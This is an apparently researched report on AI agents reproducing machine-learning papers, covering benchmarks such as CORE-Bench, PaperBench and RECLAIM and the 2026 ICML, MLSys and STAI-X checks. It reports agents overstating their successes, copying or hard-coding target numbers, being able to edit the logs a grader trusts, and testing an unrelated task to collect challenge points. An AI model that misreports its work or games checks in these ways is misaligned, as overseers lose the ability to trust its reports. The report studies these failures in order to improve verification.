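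In an invented example, judges in one laboratory rate the fluency of system A at 4.2 and system B at 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. A second laboratory repeats the study with new judges and gets 3.8 and 3.6. The coefficient of variation, without the correction for small samples, is 7.1% for A and 5.7% for B. Both laboratories rate A higher, so the comparison holds even though the scores dropped. The coefficient also depends on the scale. Shifting the same ratings of A to a scale from 0 to 4 would raise it to 9.4%.

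The 2025 round was the first to include "sanity-check" evaluations by language models alongside the human ones. A model can rate the same texts cheaply, and a large disagreement may point to a mix-up in the data or the instructions. Agreement is limited evidence that the human ratings are sound, because the model may share the judges' biases, such as a preference for longer texts. Agreement also doesn't show that a third group of people would give similar ratings.

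Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, argue that differences between repeated studies can come from the choice of judges and test items as well as from poor practice. Systematic reviews that combine many comparable studies could address both problems, but they barely exist in this field. The same team surveyed 149 researchers in 2022 and again in 2024, and found views and experience moving towards better practice. The surveys relied on researchers' own reports, so they can't show whether newer evaluations are easier to repeat.

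### A track for refutations

Failed reproductions have had few prominent venues. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues observe that researchers need much less evidence to publish a new positive finding than to overturn an old one, and that overturning one may take several teams. In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues propose that conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR review and publish such work separately. Co-authors Koustuv Sinha and Jessica Forde also help run the reproducibility challenge.

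The proposed track would cover more than failures to reproduce, since a correct number can support a misleading conclusion. For example, several papers, including one in *Nature*, warned that image and text generators will quickly get worse as they train on the output of earlier generators. Rerunning the original code would have confirmed the papers' numbers, but critics found that the experiments trained each new model only on the previous model's output. When the critics mixed real and generated data, the models got little or no worse.

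Reviewers on the track would judge whether a critique is correct, concerns a central part of the paper, is constructive and changes what the field believes. The original authors could respond. The conference would link an accepted critique to the paper it criticises, much as journals do with corrections.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the large conferences lack a way to correct their own record. The conferences can't force authors to withdraw a flawed paper after acceptance and have no procedure for attaching corrections. Critics turn to blogs or social media, where a large following can matter more than a good argument, or keep quiet. One researcher found that a new training algorithm had beaten a badly tuned baseline, but he described this only on Twitter because he believed the field would not value a paper about it.

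The evidence for the proposal is largely anecdotal, as the paper concedes. Of its five main examples of contested work, three rest on critiques by its co-authors. The paper also mentions a critique in the online journal *Distill* that had 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised, but critiques might be cited less than famous papers wherever they are published.

Some opponents think the existing system is enough, since the main tracks accept important critiques and have given awards to some. Supporters reply that reviewers are often indifferent to the older work being critiqued, and that some have ties to it. Opponents also fear petty or hostile submissions, especially against well-known researchers. Clear criteria and a right of reply would help, but criteria based on the target paper's influence would leave errors in less famous papers uncorrected.

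The hardest problem is that refutations can be wrong. One team reported that "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a defence against images altered to fool a classifier, was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. In the earlier invented example of rebuilding from the text alone, a paper still had an 80% chance of being correct after one failed attempt, so if a track published every such failure as a refutation, most of its refutations would be wrong. Before accepting a refutation based on a failed reproduction, a track should therefore ask the authors specific questions and, if resources allow, ask for a second independent run.

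## How well AI agents reproduce papers in tests

A checking agent is an AI system that, with little human help, installs and runs a paper's experiments and compares the results with those reported. Organisers began using such agents on large batches of conference papers in 2026. Controlled tests are a better guide to the agents' reliability, because the testers decide in advance which result the agent should find. The best success rates range from 100% on code known to work to 15% on papers without code.

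### What a checking agent does in a run

A checking agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that carries out the model's commands and returns their output. In the tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, a run had five steps:

1. The agent receives the paper's source text, any supplement, links to the released files, and the target metric and value. It has to find the right configuration in the paper itself.
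2. The model writes a command, for instance to download the code. The scaffold runs it, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. This can continue for up to 300 rounds.
3. When the agent needs a GPU, it reserves one. The scaffold charges the whole time against a fixed budget, even while the model is only deciding what to do next.
4. The agent writes a report on what it ran, measured and changed, and whether it thinks the result reproduced.
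5. A second language model grades the run.

In one run, the agent was checking a paper on gender bias in image generators. In round 97 it started a script that classified the faces in generated portraits as male or female, one occupation at a time. The script labelled all 12 sommeliers as male. After about eight minutes it had results for 17 occupations, and in the next round the agent looked for the 13 that were missing.

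### Re-running code that is known to work

The easiest tests use code that someone has already run successfully. CORE-Bench (Siegel et al., 2024) has 45 test papers from computer science, medicine and social science, all published as Code Ocean capsules. At the hardest level, the agent gets the readme, code and data, but no Dockerfile or run command. It has to get the code working and answer questions about the output. The best agent of 2024 solved 21% of these tasks.

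Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that agents have since nearly reached the maximum score. They read the logs of strong agents and found errors in 15 tasks, such as wrong reference answers. Another 20 allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file that came with the code. They corrected or removed these tasks and added new ones, which left 39. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved all 39, and several versions of OpenAI's Codex agent solved 38. Two Codex agents also solved all 19 tasks in a further set, mostly from engineering and physics.

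Scores depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the corrected tasks in Codex but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent with the same reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent, so a low score can reflect a poor match between model and scaffold.

The agents were also bad at judging their own work. In repeated runs with five Codex agents, 93% of attempts succeeded, but the agents reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. Their confidence did not separate successes from failures, so a checker could not use it to decide which runs to examine by hand.

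Agents can also help people who check papers. In a small randomised experiment with 20 machine learning and social science papers, people working with an agent finished about twice as fast as people working alone. The gain was probably larger than this, because a fifth of the people working alone reached the three-hour limit.

CORE-Bench excludes papers whose code does not run, so a score near 100% does not show that an agent can reproduce almost any paper with code. Human checkers spend most of their time on the kind of papers it excludes.

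### Reproducing whole tables

Artisan, an agent for software engineering papers, must write a script that rebuilds a whole table from the paper's artifact, so that other people can read the script and rerun it without the agent. Baek and Pradel (2026), in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, tested it on 60 tables from 23 papers. With GPT-5.1 it reproduced 44 of them (73%), and each table took 48 minutes and cost $0.45 on average. The simple agent that Artisan builds on reproduced 14 with the same model.

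Artisan gets the table it has to reproduce with question marks in place of the digits, and after each attempt it is told which numbers match. One paper's table reported p-values adjusted for multiple tests, but the artifact's code saved the unadjusted ones. Artisan's first script produced the unadjusted values. When these did not match, it found the discrepancy and added the adjustment.

This feedback helps the agent find real errors, but it also weakens the evidence. An agent that knows which numbers are right can try different processing steps until everything matches, much as PaperRepro could revise its code to get closer to the official result. Someone still has to read the script to check whether each step makes sense.

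A second check asks how the script got its numbers. A language model sorts the scripts into three groups:

- **Copied results:** the script prints numbers that were already in the artifact or the paper. Artisan rejects these.
- **Last-mile reproduction:** the script recalculates the table from saved raw data, but skips the slow experiment.
- **Full reproduction:** the script runs as much of the experiment as possible.

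Without this check, the number of copied tables rose from two to 21. In a test on 90 scripts, the check caught 27 of the 30 that copied results but accepted the other three as last-mile reproductions, which confirm the analysis but not the data behind it. Of Artisan's 44 successes, 24 were full reproductions and 20 were last-mile ones.

Baek and Pradel started with 114 papers from 2024 whose artifacts had earned the Available and Reusable badges. They dropped papers that lacked Docker, needed commercial models or GPUs, or took too long. They tried to reproduce the remaining 32 by hand, and for nine of them they could not reproduce a single table in eight hours, despite the badges. Artisan's 73% therefore applies to tables that a person had already reproduced and that needed no GPU.

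### Rebuilding papers from the text

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents could reproduce 20 papers selected for spotlights or talks at ICML 2024 without the authors' code. The agents had to understand each paper's contribution, write the code and run the experiments.

Each paper has a grading rubric, a tree of requirements that the testers wrote with the paper's authors. The top of the tree covers the whole paper, and each branch splits into smaller requirements until a grader can mark each one yes or no. The 20 trees contain 8,316 yes-or-no items, or about 416 per paper. The agent's score is the weighted share of items it got right.

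The score is therefore not a reproduction rate. Suppose a rubric gives half its weight to correct code, a quarter to running the experiments and a quarter to matching results. An agent that writes 60% of the code correctly and runs nothing scores 30% without reproducing any results.

The best agent in the first tests, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. Doctoral students and graduates in machine learning attempted three of the papers and scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts. OpenAI's o1, the best model on those papers, scored 26.6%. These figures date from April 2025 and are a poor guide to current agents.

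Some later scores come from PaperBench Code-Dev, a lighter version of the test. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) explains that the Code-Dev grader reads the code without running it or checking the results. A high score means that the code looks right, so it is not comparable with a score on the full test.

### RECLAIM and the effect of what authors release

CORE-Bench and PaperBench specify what the agent receives. RECLAIM, which Salunkhe and colleagues released in September 2026, instead uses whatever researchers made available with 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. Each agent got one attempt per paper and had to reach the target result within a budget of 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours, depending on the paper. The table shows how many papers each agent reproduced.

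| Agent | Code, data and weights (34 papers) | Code and data, no weights (33) | No code (33) | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) | 9 (27%) | 4 (12%) | $13.66 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 (26%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) | $18.56 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) | 2 (6%) | $10.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 (9%) | 5 (15%) | 2 (6%) | $6.17 |

Every agent did worst without code. The effect of missing weights is much less clear. Only DeepSeek's rate fell noticeably, from 14 of 34 papers to 9 of 33, and that drop could be chance. All the rates are uncertain because each group has so few papers. The 95% interval is about 26% to 58% for DeepSeek's 41%, and about 7% to 31% for Muse Spark's 15%.

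Stronger agents mostly came closer to a paper's result without fully reproducing it. On the papers without weights, DeepSeek earned at least partial credit in 22 of 33 runs and Muse Spark in 23, compared with nine for MiniMax. But the best agent had only four more full reproductions on these papers than the worst.

Lack of computing power does not explain the failures. Failed runs used an average of 29% of their budget, and all runs together used 1,888 of 10,208 available GPU-hours. In the 48 runs with a 96-hour budget, the agents used 6.2% of it and reproduced one result. The papers in those runs may be harder, since more of them require a full training run. Still, most agents gave up or declared themselves finished long before the budget ran out.

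Salunkhe and colleagues left out stronger models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, because of the cost, although they used Claude Sonnet 5 as the grader. They also used the same plain scaffold for all four models, and the CORE-Bench results show how much a scaffold can change a score. The rates are therefore closer to a lower limit for 2026 than to what the best agents could do. However, all four models came out after the papers and may have seen the released code in training, which would inflate the figures in the first two columns.

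Even with stronger models, agents still often fail to reproduce findings, at least outside machine learning. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 85 claims from materials science. The best setup reproduced 53% of them. Agents again did worst when they had to work out the procedure from the paper's text alone.

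### What the rates imply for a whole conference

RECLAIM has about equal numbers of papers at each release level, but a conference does not. As mentioned earlier, 33% of the verified NeurIPS papers came with code, data and weights, 44% lacked weights and 13% lacked code. If the best agent at each level checked all of them, the share it reproduced would be

0.33 × 0.41 + 0.44 × 0.27 + 0.13 × 0.15 ≈ 0.27,

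counting the remaining 10% as not reproduced. The sample came from a collection of 3,414 NeurIPS 2025 papers, so this would be about 930 papers. With the average rate of the four agents, it would be 18%, or about 630.

The estimate is probably too high for these four agents, because it uses the best agent at each level, chosen after the results were known, and because RECLAIM excludes papers whose target needs more than 96 H100-hours or a paid model. Newer agents would raise the rate.

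If all the papers without code had come with code and data, and the agents had then done as well on them as on similar papers, the total would rise by 0.13 × (0.27 − 0.15), or less than two percentage points. Better agents would raise it much more, because 77% of the papers already have code and most of the agents' runs on those papers fail.

Running an agent once on each of the roughly 3,070 papers it could attempt would cost about $42,000 at DeepSeek's average of $13.66 per run, excluding grading. That is cheap compared with human work, but about three quarters of the runs would not reproduce the paper, and someone would have to find out why.

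### How a program grades the runs

Agents' own reports of success are unreliable. In RECLAIM, the agents reported success in 128 runs, but the grader confirmed only 73. MiniMax claimed 43 reproductions, of which the grader accepted at most ten. DeepSeek underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the grader confirmed 27.

The grader, a language model with command-line access, checks the agent's reported results without repeating the experiment. If an agent reports 98.7% accuracy for the digit classifier, for example, the grader looks for the command that produced this number, then checks whether the program evaluated the right model on all 10,000 test images. If the agent saved the predictions, the grader can count the correct ones itself.

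The grader scores each run from 0 to 10, and a run needs at least 8 to count as a reproduction. A faithful run that clearly misses the tolerance gets 6. A run gets zero for serious violations, such as copying the number from the paper, writing it directly into the code, or reporting a different quantity instead. The grader disqualified 53 of the 400 runs for such violations.

To test the grader, three people divided up the same runs and scored them without seeing its scores. Their judgments of which runs were reproductions matched the grader's with an F1 of 0.82. If the people had also counted 73 successes, about 60 runs would be on both lists, and each list would have about 13 that the other lacked. The total would be right, but a reader interested in one particular paper would face a risk of about one in six that a reproduction confirmed by the grader was not one. Since only one person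 scored each run, we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

Other graders have similar accuracy. The model that grades PaperBench reached an F1 of 0.83 on single rubric items, which are easier to judge than a whole run. Huang and colleagues had experts score 40 runs on a five-point scale, and the grader's score was within one point of the expert's in 80% of cases. A run counts as a success if it scores at least four, so a one-point difference can turn a success into a failure.

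The agents in RECLAIM could edit the log files that the grader uses as evidence, and the system had no way to detect this. Salunkhe and colleagues told the grader to distrust the logs, but it would be better for the scaffold to save a copy that the agent can't edit.

### Agents as artifact evaluators

Some agents try to do the work of an artifact committee, which involves more than matching numbers. ArtifactCopilot, described in *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, collects evidence in a fixed order, following a scoring guide based on the ACM's badge rules, and decides which badge an artifact deserves. Its decisions agreed with the reference badges in 70.56% of cases, more than any other system tested, and it was the only one to finish every repeated run. Eight experienced researchers who used its reports felt more confident and found the evidence more easily.

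Agreement of about 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how common each badge was, since always awarding the most common one might agree as often. The reports may be more useful because they help a person decide.

Other tools assess reproducibility without rerunning the experiment. Amougou Mbida and Angermeir (2026), in *An Agentic Approach Towards Replication Package Quality Evaluation*, built an agent that inspects an artifact for missing parts, such as exact commands. It agreed with a manual check on 75.4% of the criteria, but was tested on only five artifacts, all familiar to the researchers. ARA, by Riehl, Marin and colleagues (2026), reads only the paper and judges whether the description is complete enough to follow. It was right in 61% of cases. Such tools can alert authors to gaps before they submit, but they cannot confirm a result.

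### Telling the agent's failures from the paper's

A run can fail because of a problem with the agent, the environment or the paper, and only a problem with the paper is a reason to doubt the published work.

| Cause | Example from the tests | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | It runs the wrong experiment | A person or another agent succeeds with the same files on the same machine |
| Environment | A library has no version for the machine's processor | The same commands work on another machine |
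| Paper or artifact | The released settings contradict the paper | Different checkers fail at the same point and can show the contradiction |

In RECLAIM, the agents' most common mistake was to implement a method without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers. The two strongest agents did this less often. Agents also ran the wrong experiment in 46 runs and never started one in 13. They ran the authors' own main program in 79% of successful runs (58 of 73) and 54% of failed runs (160 of 299). In CORE-Bench, where the code is known to work, the most common error was calculating the wrong quantity, which caused 18 of 56 failures.

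RECLAIM ran on machines with ARM processors, for which some Python packages have no ready-made version. This caused five of MiniMax's eight build failures on papers with full releases. DeepSeek met the same problem and in one case built the package from its source code. In another, it used an untested substitute, and the grader disqualified the run. Whether an environment problem leads to failure can therefore depend partly on how well the agent handles it.

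In 38 RECLAIM runs, the agent measured the wrong released file or model, and stronger agents did so no less often. The agents were not always at fault, because for seven papers a released model description or settings file contradicted the paper. Baek and Pradel found 20 errors in papers or artifacts with Artisan's help. Of the ten tables that no agent could reproduce, five failed because the artifact's saved results differed from what its code produced, and one failed because of a faulty script. For the other four, Artisan reached its limit of 30 steps after spending more than half of them looking through files.

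Many failures cannot be assigned to any of these categories with certainty. They include the 76 RECLAIM runs, almost a quarter of all failed runs, in which the agent ran the right experiment but its result fell outside the tolerance. Reproducing the 100 papers by hand on the same machines would have helped to find the cause, but nobody had done this. Baek and Pradel avoided much of this uncertainty by first reproducing every table themselves, which takes up to eight hours per paper. It would take less time to repeat only the unclear runs with new seeds and a second agent, and have a person check the cases where both agents get the same wrong number.

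## Three conference-scale checks by AI agents in 2026

In 2026, AI agents checked papers from three conferences. For ICML, volunteers ran their own agents on accepted papers of their choice and published what they found. MLSys used an agent in its artifact evaluation. STAI-X, a much smaller conference, checked all 36 of its papers and would not publish a paper until its authors had resolved the problems found.

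### The rules of the ICML challenge

Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, ran a challenge from 15 July to 2 August to reproduce the major claims of every ICML 2026 paper. Participants chose a paper and a coding agent, and gave the agent the paper with a list of its main claims. If the authors had released no code, data or weights, the agent still had to attempt the experiment from the text.

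Each attempt ended in a logbook, a set of web pages in a fixed order:

1. A summary page stated whether the main claim held, and compared the attempt with a full replication in scope, hardware, time and cost.
2. Each claim had its own page with the commands, their output and the running time, which the logbook software recorded automatically.
3. A final page held the scripts, settings and results that someone else would need to run everything again.

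The agent was supposed to run at least one substantial experiment for every empirical claim. It could use a small "toy" version only if the real one was unavailable or infeasible. According to the organisers' questions page (Hugging Face, 2026), participants could also replace a commercial language model with a similar open one, unless the model was itself the paper's contribution. The organisers counted this as a full reproduction, although it is a replication in a new setting.

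A program called the Logbook Judge read each logbook and gave every claim a verdict:

| Verdict | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The agent fully reproduced the claim | 2 |
| Falsified | The agent showed that the claim was wrong | 2 |
| Toy | The agent tested the claim only at a small scale | 1 |
| Inconclusive | The evidence did not settle the claim | 0 |

Participants who found errors therefore earned as much as those who confirmed results. Only one logbook per paper counted for each participant. The first 750 people to apply each got $20 of computing credit, according to Hugging Face's launch page. At $2 per H100-hour, that would buy about ten hours, so many participants could not have done a large training run without their own money or hardware.

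### What the ICML counts mean

In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. The categories in the table overlap because agents could verify one claim in a paper and reject another.

| Outcome | Papers | Share of the 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
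| At least one falsified or contested claim | about 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from independent teams | 242 | 11% |

The 51% is a lenient measure. Suppose every paper had five claims and an agent had only a 13% chance of verifying each one, independently of the others. The share of papers with at least one verified claim would still be

1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 50%.

Claims in the same paper tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance of reproducing any one claim was probably higher. But the share of fully reproduced papers is much more useful to someone who wants to rely on a whole paper.

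The 11% understates how often agents disagreed, because only papers with at least two logbooks could have conflicting results. Papers averaged about three logbooks, but some must have had many more than others, so the rate among papers that several teams checked could be well above 11%.

Abid also gives a total of 35,908 extracted claims. The logbooks of the two highest-ranked participants averaged about 5.4 claims each, and at that rate 2,226 papers would have about 12,000 claims. The larger number probably counts the same claim several times or includes claims from papers that nobody checked, so it isn't a reliable count of the different claims that agents tested.

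Participants also chose their own papers, and because they earned points for each claim, they had an incentive to pick papers that were easy to check. The top two participants published 363 and 352 logbooks, about 19 a day each and together a tenth of the total. Nobody could have read that many papers closely that quickly, so the agents must have done most of this work unsupervised. For these reasons, none of the shares in the table can be generalized to ICML papers as a whole. Many of the inconclusive results came from missing artifacts or small-scale tests.

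The challenge did find real errors. Abid lists four kinds of confirmed problem:

- One theorem about robustness was flawed.
- Some counterexamples appeared only after a long time, so short experiments had missed them.
- In one case, the theory analysed one loss function (the quantity that training minimises) and the code used another.
- Padding tokens had distorted an evaluation. These are filler that makes texts the same length so that a model can process them together.

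Counting padding tokens when measuring accuracy can cause a large error. In an invented example, a model predicts 60 of 80 real tokens correctly, which is 75%. If the evaluation script also counts 20 padding tokens that the model always gets right, the accuracy rises to 80%. Rerunning the script would reproduce the 80%, so an agent has to read the script to find the mistake. When contacted by the organisers, several authors confirmed findings and began to correct their papers.

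### Two verdicts on one corollary

A user who replied to a post by ProCreations, the second-place participant, downloaded the challenge's records and found 405 claims that were marked "verified" in one logbook and "falsified" in another. These claims came from 240 papers, close to the organisers' count of 242. ProCreations had 267 claims marked as falsified, and other agents had verified 142 of those claims, worded identically.

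One of these was Corollary 5.6 of a paper that Tang, who also tried to reproduce it, lists as *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers*. The corollary concerns a "balanced" choice of learning rates and covers values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. The two agents tested different values:

| Participant | Values of α | Network widths | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCreations | 2/3 | 60 | The balanced choice is a local maximum | Falsified |
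| AceVikings | 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5, with a miss at 0.66 | 3 | The claim holds; the miss reflects slow convergence | Verified |

ProCreations' agent calculated the curvature at the balanced point. Curvature is positive at the bottom of a valley and negative at the top of a hill. The curvature was negative at all 60 widths, which contradicted the corollary.

An invented formula shows how both agents could have measured correctly. Suppose the curvature for a network of width n is

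c = (2/3 − α) − 1/n.

| α | Width 10 | Width 100 | Width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.157 | 0.166 |
| 0.66 | −0.093 | −0.003 | 0.006 |
| 2/3 | −0.100 | −0.010 | −0.001 |

At 0.5 the curvature is positive at every width in the table. At 0.66 it starts negative and becomes positive only above a width of 150, so someone who tested a few small networks could reasonably attribute the miss to slow convergence. At exactly 2/3 it stays negative however wide the network is.

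The user who compared the logbooks thought the endpoint test was the better experiment. It is the better test of the corollary as written, since a single exception refutes a general statement. But a reader who wants to use the result may care more that it held at the four values inside the range. If ProCreations' calculation is right, the corollary might only need "up to and including 2/3" changed to "below 2/3", and none of the four verdicts covered that kind of correction.

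The Logbook Judge assessed each of the two logbooks on its own evidence, without comparing them, so a verdict described the logbook and not the paper. One language model, GLM-5.2, assigned every verdict, so more logbooks on a paper would not correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

### Refutations that say little about the paper

Some supposed refutations were themselves wrong. Dong and colleagues describe one that the organisers withdrew because of mismatched time units. In an invented example, a paper reports that a new program takes 40 milliseconds and an old one takes 90. The agent measures 38 milliseconds for the new program and 0.09 seconds for the old one. If it compares 38 with 0.09 without converting the units, the new program seems more than 400 times slower, when it is actually more than twice as fast. Both programs ran correctly, and the mistake was in the comparison.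 A person can catch it by asking whether such a large gap is plausible.

Other refutations were correct but narrow. ProCreations' *Falsification logbook* rejects all six claims of a paper on how well language models reason about relations. The agent ran no models and spent a few seconds recalculating figures from the paper's own tables. One claim was that performance dropped by 45% as the problems became more complex, but the agent calculated a drop of 26.13 points, or 35.19%. The authors should correct such a mistake, but the models still did worse on harder problems, which is probably what most readers would take from the paper. The six refutations earned as many points as six large experiments would have.

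In ProCreations' *Reproducibility logbook*, the agent rejected a claim because the formula in the challenge's list of claims did not match the paper's main theorem. If the list contains a copying error, the verdict is not evidence against the paper. A checker should compare each listed claim with the paper before testing it.

Points also encouraged participants to seek better verdicts. In *Claude Code traces preview*, a participant's instructions to an agent list the verdicts on a paper that had won an ICML award. The logbook had earned five of ten points, and the participant told the agent to aim for five more. An agent can earn points by running a better experiment, as the organisers intended, or by presenting the same evidence more persuasively. The organisers required a record of the agent's full session only for two special prizes, so for most logbooks nobody can check which the agent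 did.

Some logbooks did not test the paper they chose. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, chose a paper on a method for running language models on long texts. The agent instead gave ten mathematics problems to a commercial model, twice each, and reported 30% accuracy, a result that did not depend on whether the paper's method worked. It estimated that this would earn two points for toy-scale tests.

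### Training logs at MLSys

The MLSys agent identified problems in the artifacts, the authors repaired or explained them, and the agent then checked their responses, much as in ordinary artifact evaluation. This account comes from Dong and colleagues' summary of an August 2026 report by Juncheng Yang.

For some papers, the agent reviewed the authors' training logs instead of repeating the full training. This is a sensible compromise when a run would take weeks, although logs are much more useful for finding honest mistakes than fraud. A badge for such a paper should state that the agent read the logs, because readers may otherwise assume that it trained the model.

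### How the STAI-X audit worked

STAI-X asked authors for more information than the other two checks did. Dong and colleagues, who built and ran the system, gave every paper a private project on GitHub where its authors, the agent and the reviewers could see the same records. The audit had six steps:

1. The authors filled in a checklist with a row for each table and figure. They gave the command that produces it, the expected output and running time, and how far the result may differ from the published one. They also stated whether outsiders could reproduce all, part or none of it.
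2. A "checker" agent examined each result and ran the code, with a limit of 30 minutes per result.
3. A second agent, the "verifier", reviewed the evidence and decided whether the authors needed to do anything.
4. Human reviewers approved or rejected each proposed request before the authors saw it.
5. The authors replied and, if necessary, changed their code.
6. The agents checked the response, and a human reviewer decided whether to close the issue.

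Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed example. A table lists errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models, but the authors' script prints 0.64 and 0.36. The authors reply that the script printed the mean squared error under the heading "root mean squared error". After they add the missing square root, the script prints 0.80 and 0.60, matching the table, and the reviewer closes the issue.

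The agents recorded the state of each result i as

Sᵢ = (Eᵢ, Fᵢ, Mᵢ).

E records whether the run produced new output, F lists the problems found, such as missing data, and M records whether the output matched the paper. The verifier then decided separately whether to ask the authors for anything:

Aᵢ = q(Sᵢ, Dᵢ, B, P).

Here D is what the authors declared about the result, B is the time and hardware available, and P is the conference's policy. The function q is a set of instructions to a language model, so the same inputs can lead to different decisions.

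This separation keeps the system from treating everything the agent can't run as the authors' fault. If an experiment takes five hours, the agent can't finish it in 30 minutes, but that alone is no reason to contact the authors. If the agent also finds that the central part of the code is missing, it should ask the authors for that code.

### What the STAI-X audit found

The first round covered 74 figures and 59 tables. "New output" in the table means only that the code produced fresh numbers or plot data, possibly from a reduced experiment.

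| Outcome of the run | Authors needed to act | No action needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New output | 3 | 45 | 48 |
| No new output | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| All results | 20 | 113 | 133 |

The 20 results became 20 issues across ten papers. Fourteen of the issues were missing code, nine of them from a single paper. The other six issues involved faulty code, crashes and missing data.

The audit was shallow for many results. The agents could not fully reproduce 68 results from 27 papers because of limited time or resources, though they still found a problem that the authors could fix in six of them. (These 68 results are a different group from the 68 failed runs that needed no action.) All the agents together spent only 6.34 hours running commands, or just under three minutes per result, so most of their work must have been reading code and planning.

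All ten teams updated their code, and two also revised their papers. After checking the changes, the agents recommended closing 15 of the 20 issues. For nine of these, they had run the code successfully. For the other six, they had confirmed only that the missing code had been added, because time limits or unavailable data still prevented a full run.

People closed the other five issues. In one, the agent had reported a missing calculation, which a reviewer found elsewhere in the repository. In another, the reviewer confirmed that a figure of running times could be redrawn from the authors' measurements, and accepted that nobody had measured all the times again. The other three needed further explanation from the authors. In one of these, a reviewer asked which settings and label files belonged to a demonstration and said that a full rerun was unnecessary. The author answered within six hours,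 and the reviewer ran the demonstration and closed the issue within 15 hours of asking.

"All issues closed" therefore means that the authors had answered every request, which is weaker than having reproduced every result. This is still useful because the audit gives later readers more complete code.

### What the checklists changed

To measure the effect of the checklists, Dong and colleagues re-audited the ten papers that had issues, three times with the authors' completed checklists and three times with blank ones. Each audit covered the same 39 results. The table shows how many results the agent judged to require action from the authors.

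| Repeat | Completed checklist | Blank checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 28 |
| 2 | 25 | 29 |
| 3 | 21 | 27 |
| Total, out of 117 | 68 (58%) | 84 (72%) |

The agent could have flagged different results each time, even though the counts of 22, 25 and 21 look fairly stable. Two audits that flag 22 and 21 of 39 results might have as few as four flagged results in common. To measure consistency, we would need to know how often the repeats agreed on each result.

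The completed checklists helped the agent plan its work. One listed six to ten hours for the first part of an experiment and gave a separate command for the later analysis. In all three audits with this checklist, the agent skipped the first part, tried the analysis and found that its script was missing. In another paper, the authors had promised a script for calculating the values in a figure, and in all three audits the agent asked for the script after failing to find it. An agent with a blank checklist also noticed that the script was missing but treated it as optional.

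The checklists could also hide problems. For one table, the authors directed the agent to saved results, and all three audits assembled the table from those. With a blank checklist, one agent traced the numbers back to the code that had generated the data and found that it used a different threshold from the paper's. The table matched in both cases, so comparing the numbers would not have revealed the discrepancy.

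We can't tell from these tests whether fewer requests are better, because nobody established which requests were justified. Some of the 16 additional requests with blank checklists may have been unnecessary, and others may have identified real faults that the authors' explanations concealed. The comparison also left out the 26 papers without issues, where a misleading checklist would have done the most harm.

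Authors may also learn to write checklists that discourage requests. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a system for assessing NeurIPS checklists gave better assessments when the explanations were rewritten, although the papers hadn't changed. One remedy would be to audit a random sample of results without showing the agent the checklist, and have a person examine any problem that appears only in that audit. This would take more computing time but little extra human work if the sample is small.

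### What people still decided

| Check | Work by agents and programs | Decisions by people |
|---|---|---|
| ICML | Ran most experiments; assigned every verdict | Participants chose papers; organisers reviewed prize candidates and some disputed findings |
| MLSys | Found problems; checked authors' responses and some training logs | Authors decided how to repair or explain a problem |
| STAI-X | Ran code; proposed requests; recommended whether to close issues | Reviewers approved requests, compared plots with the paper and closed issues |

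STAI-X gave people the most control over individual results. Its reviewers compared every newly generated plot with the published one, because Dong and colleagues did not trust the agent to do this alone. This was feasible with 36 papers. An unjustified request could also have kept a paper out of the proceedings, since papers with open issues were not included.

At ICML, people mostly looked at logbooks after the program had assigned its verdicts. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), the organisers read the leading logbooks themselves and did not award prizes on leaderboard points alone. Most of the 6,816 logbooks did not get that attention. Abid concludes that people are still needed to spot flawed assumptions, interpret long-run behaviour and judge results that can't be reduced to a number. Hugging Face froze the verdicts at the deadline, so a participant who later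 finds a mistake can correct the logbook but not its verdict. Anyone who looks up a paper on the public board should therefore read the logbook's evidence and check whether other logbooks on the same paper disagree.

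## Checking large volumes of agent-produced experiments

The 2026 conference checks covered papers that people had submitted under their own names. But an organisation that uses AI agents to run experiments and write them up may collect thousands of results that nobody has read closely. Many of the results tested so far have faults. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write 135 papers extending published work in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and 114 failed an integrity check.

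### What changes when an agent runs the experiments

Agents can repeat an experiment cheaply, so a reported number may be the best of many. Suppose a method's accuracy varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The best of 20 runs will on average be about 1.1 points above the method's true mean. Re-running the code with the recorded seed gives the same flattering number. Even ten fresh seeds may not expose it, because a single honest run can differ from their mean by up to

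2.26 × 0.6 × √(1 + 1/10) ≈ 1.4 points

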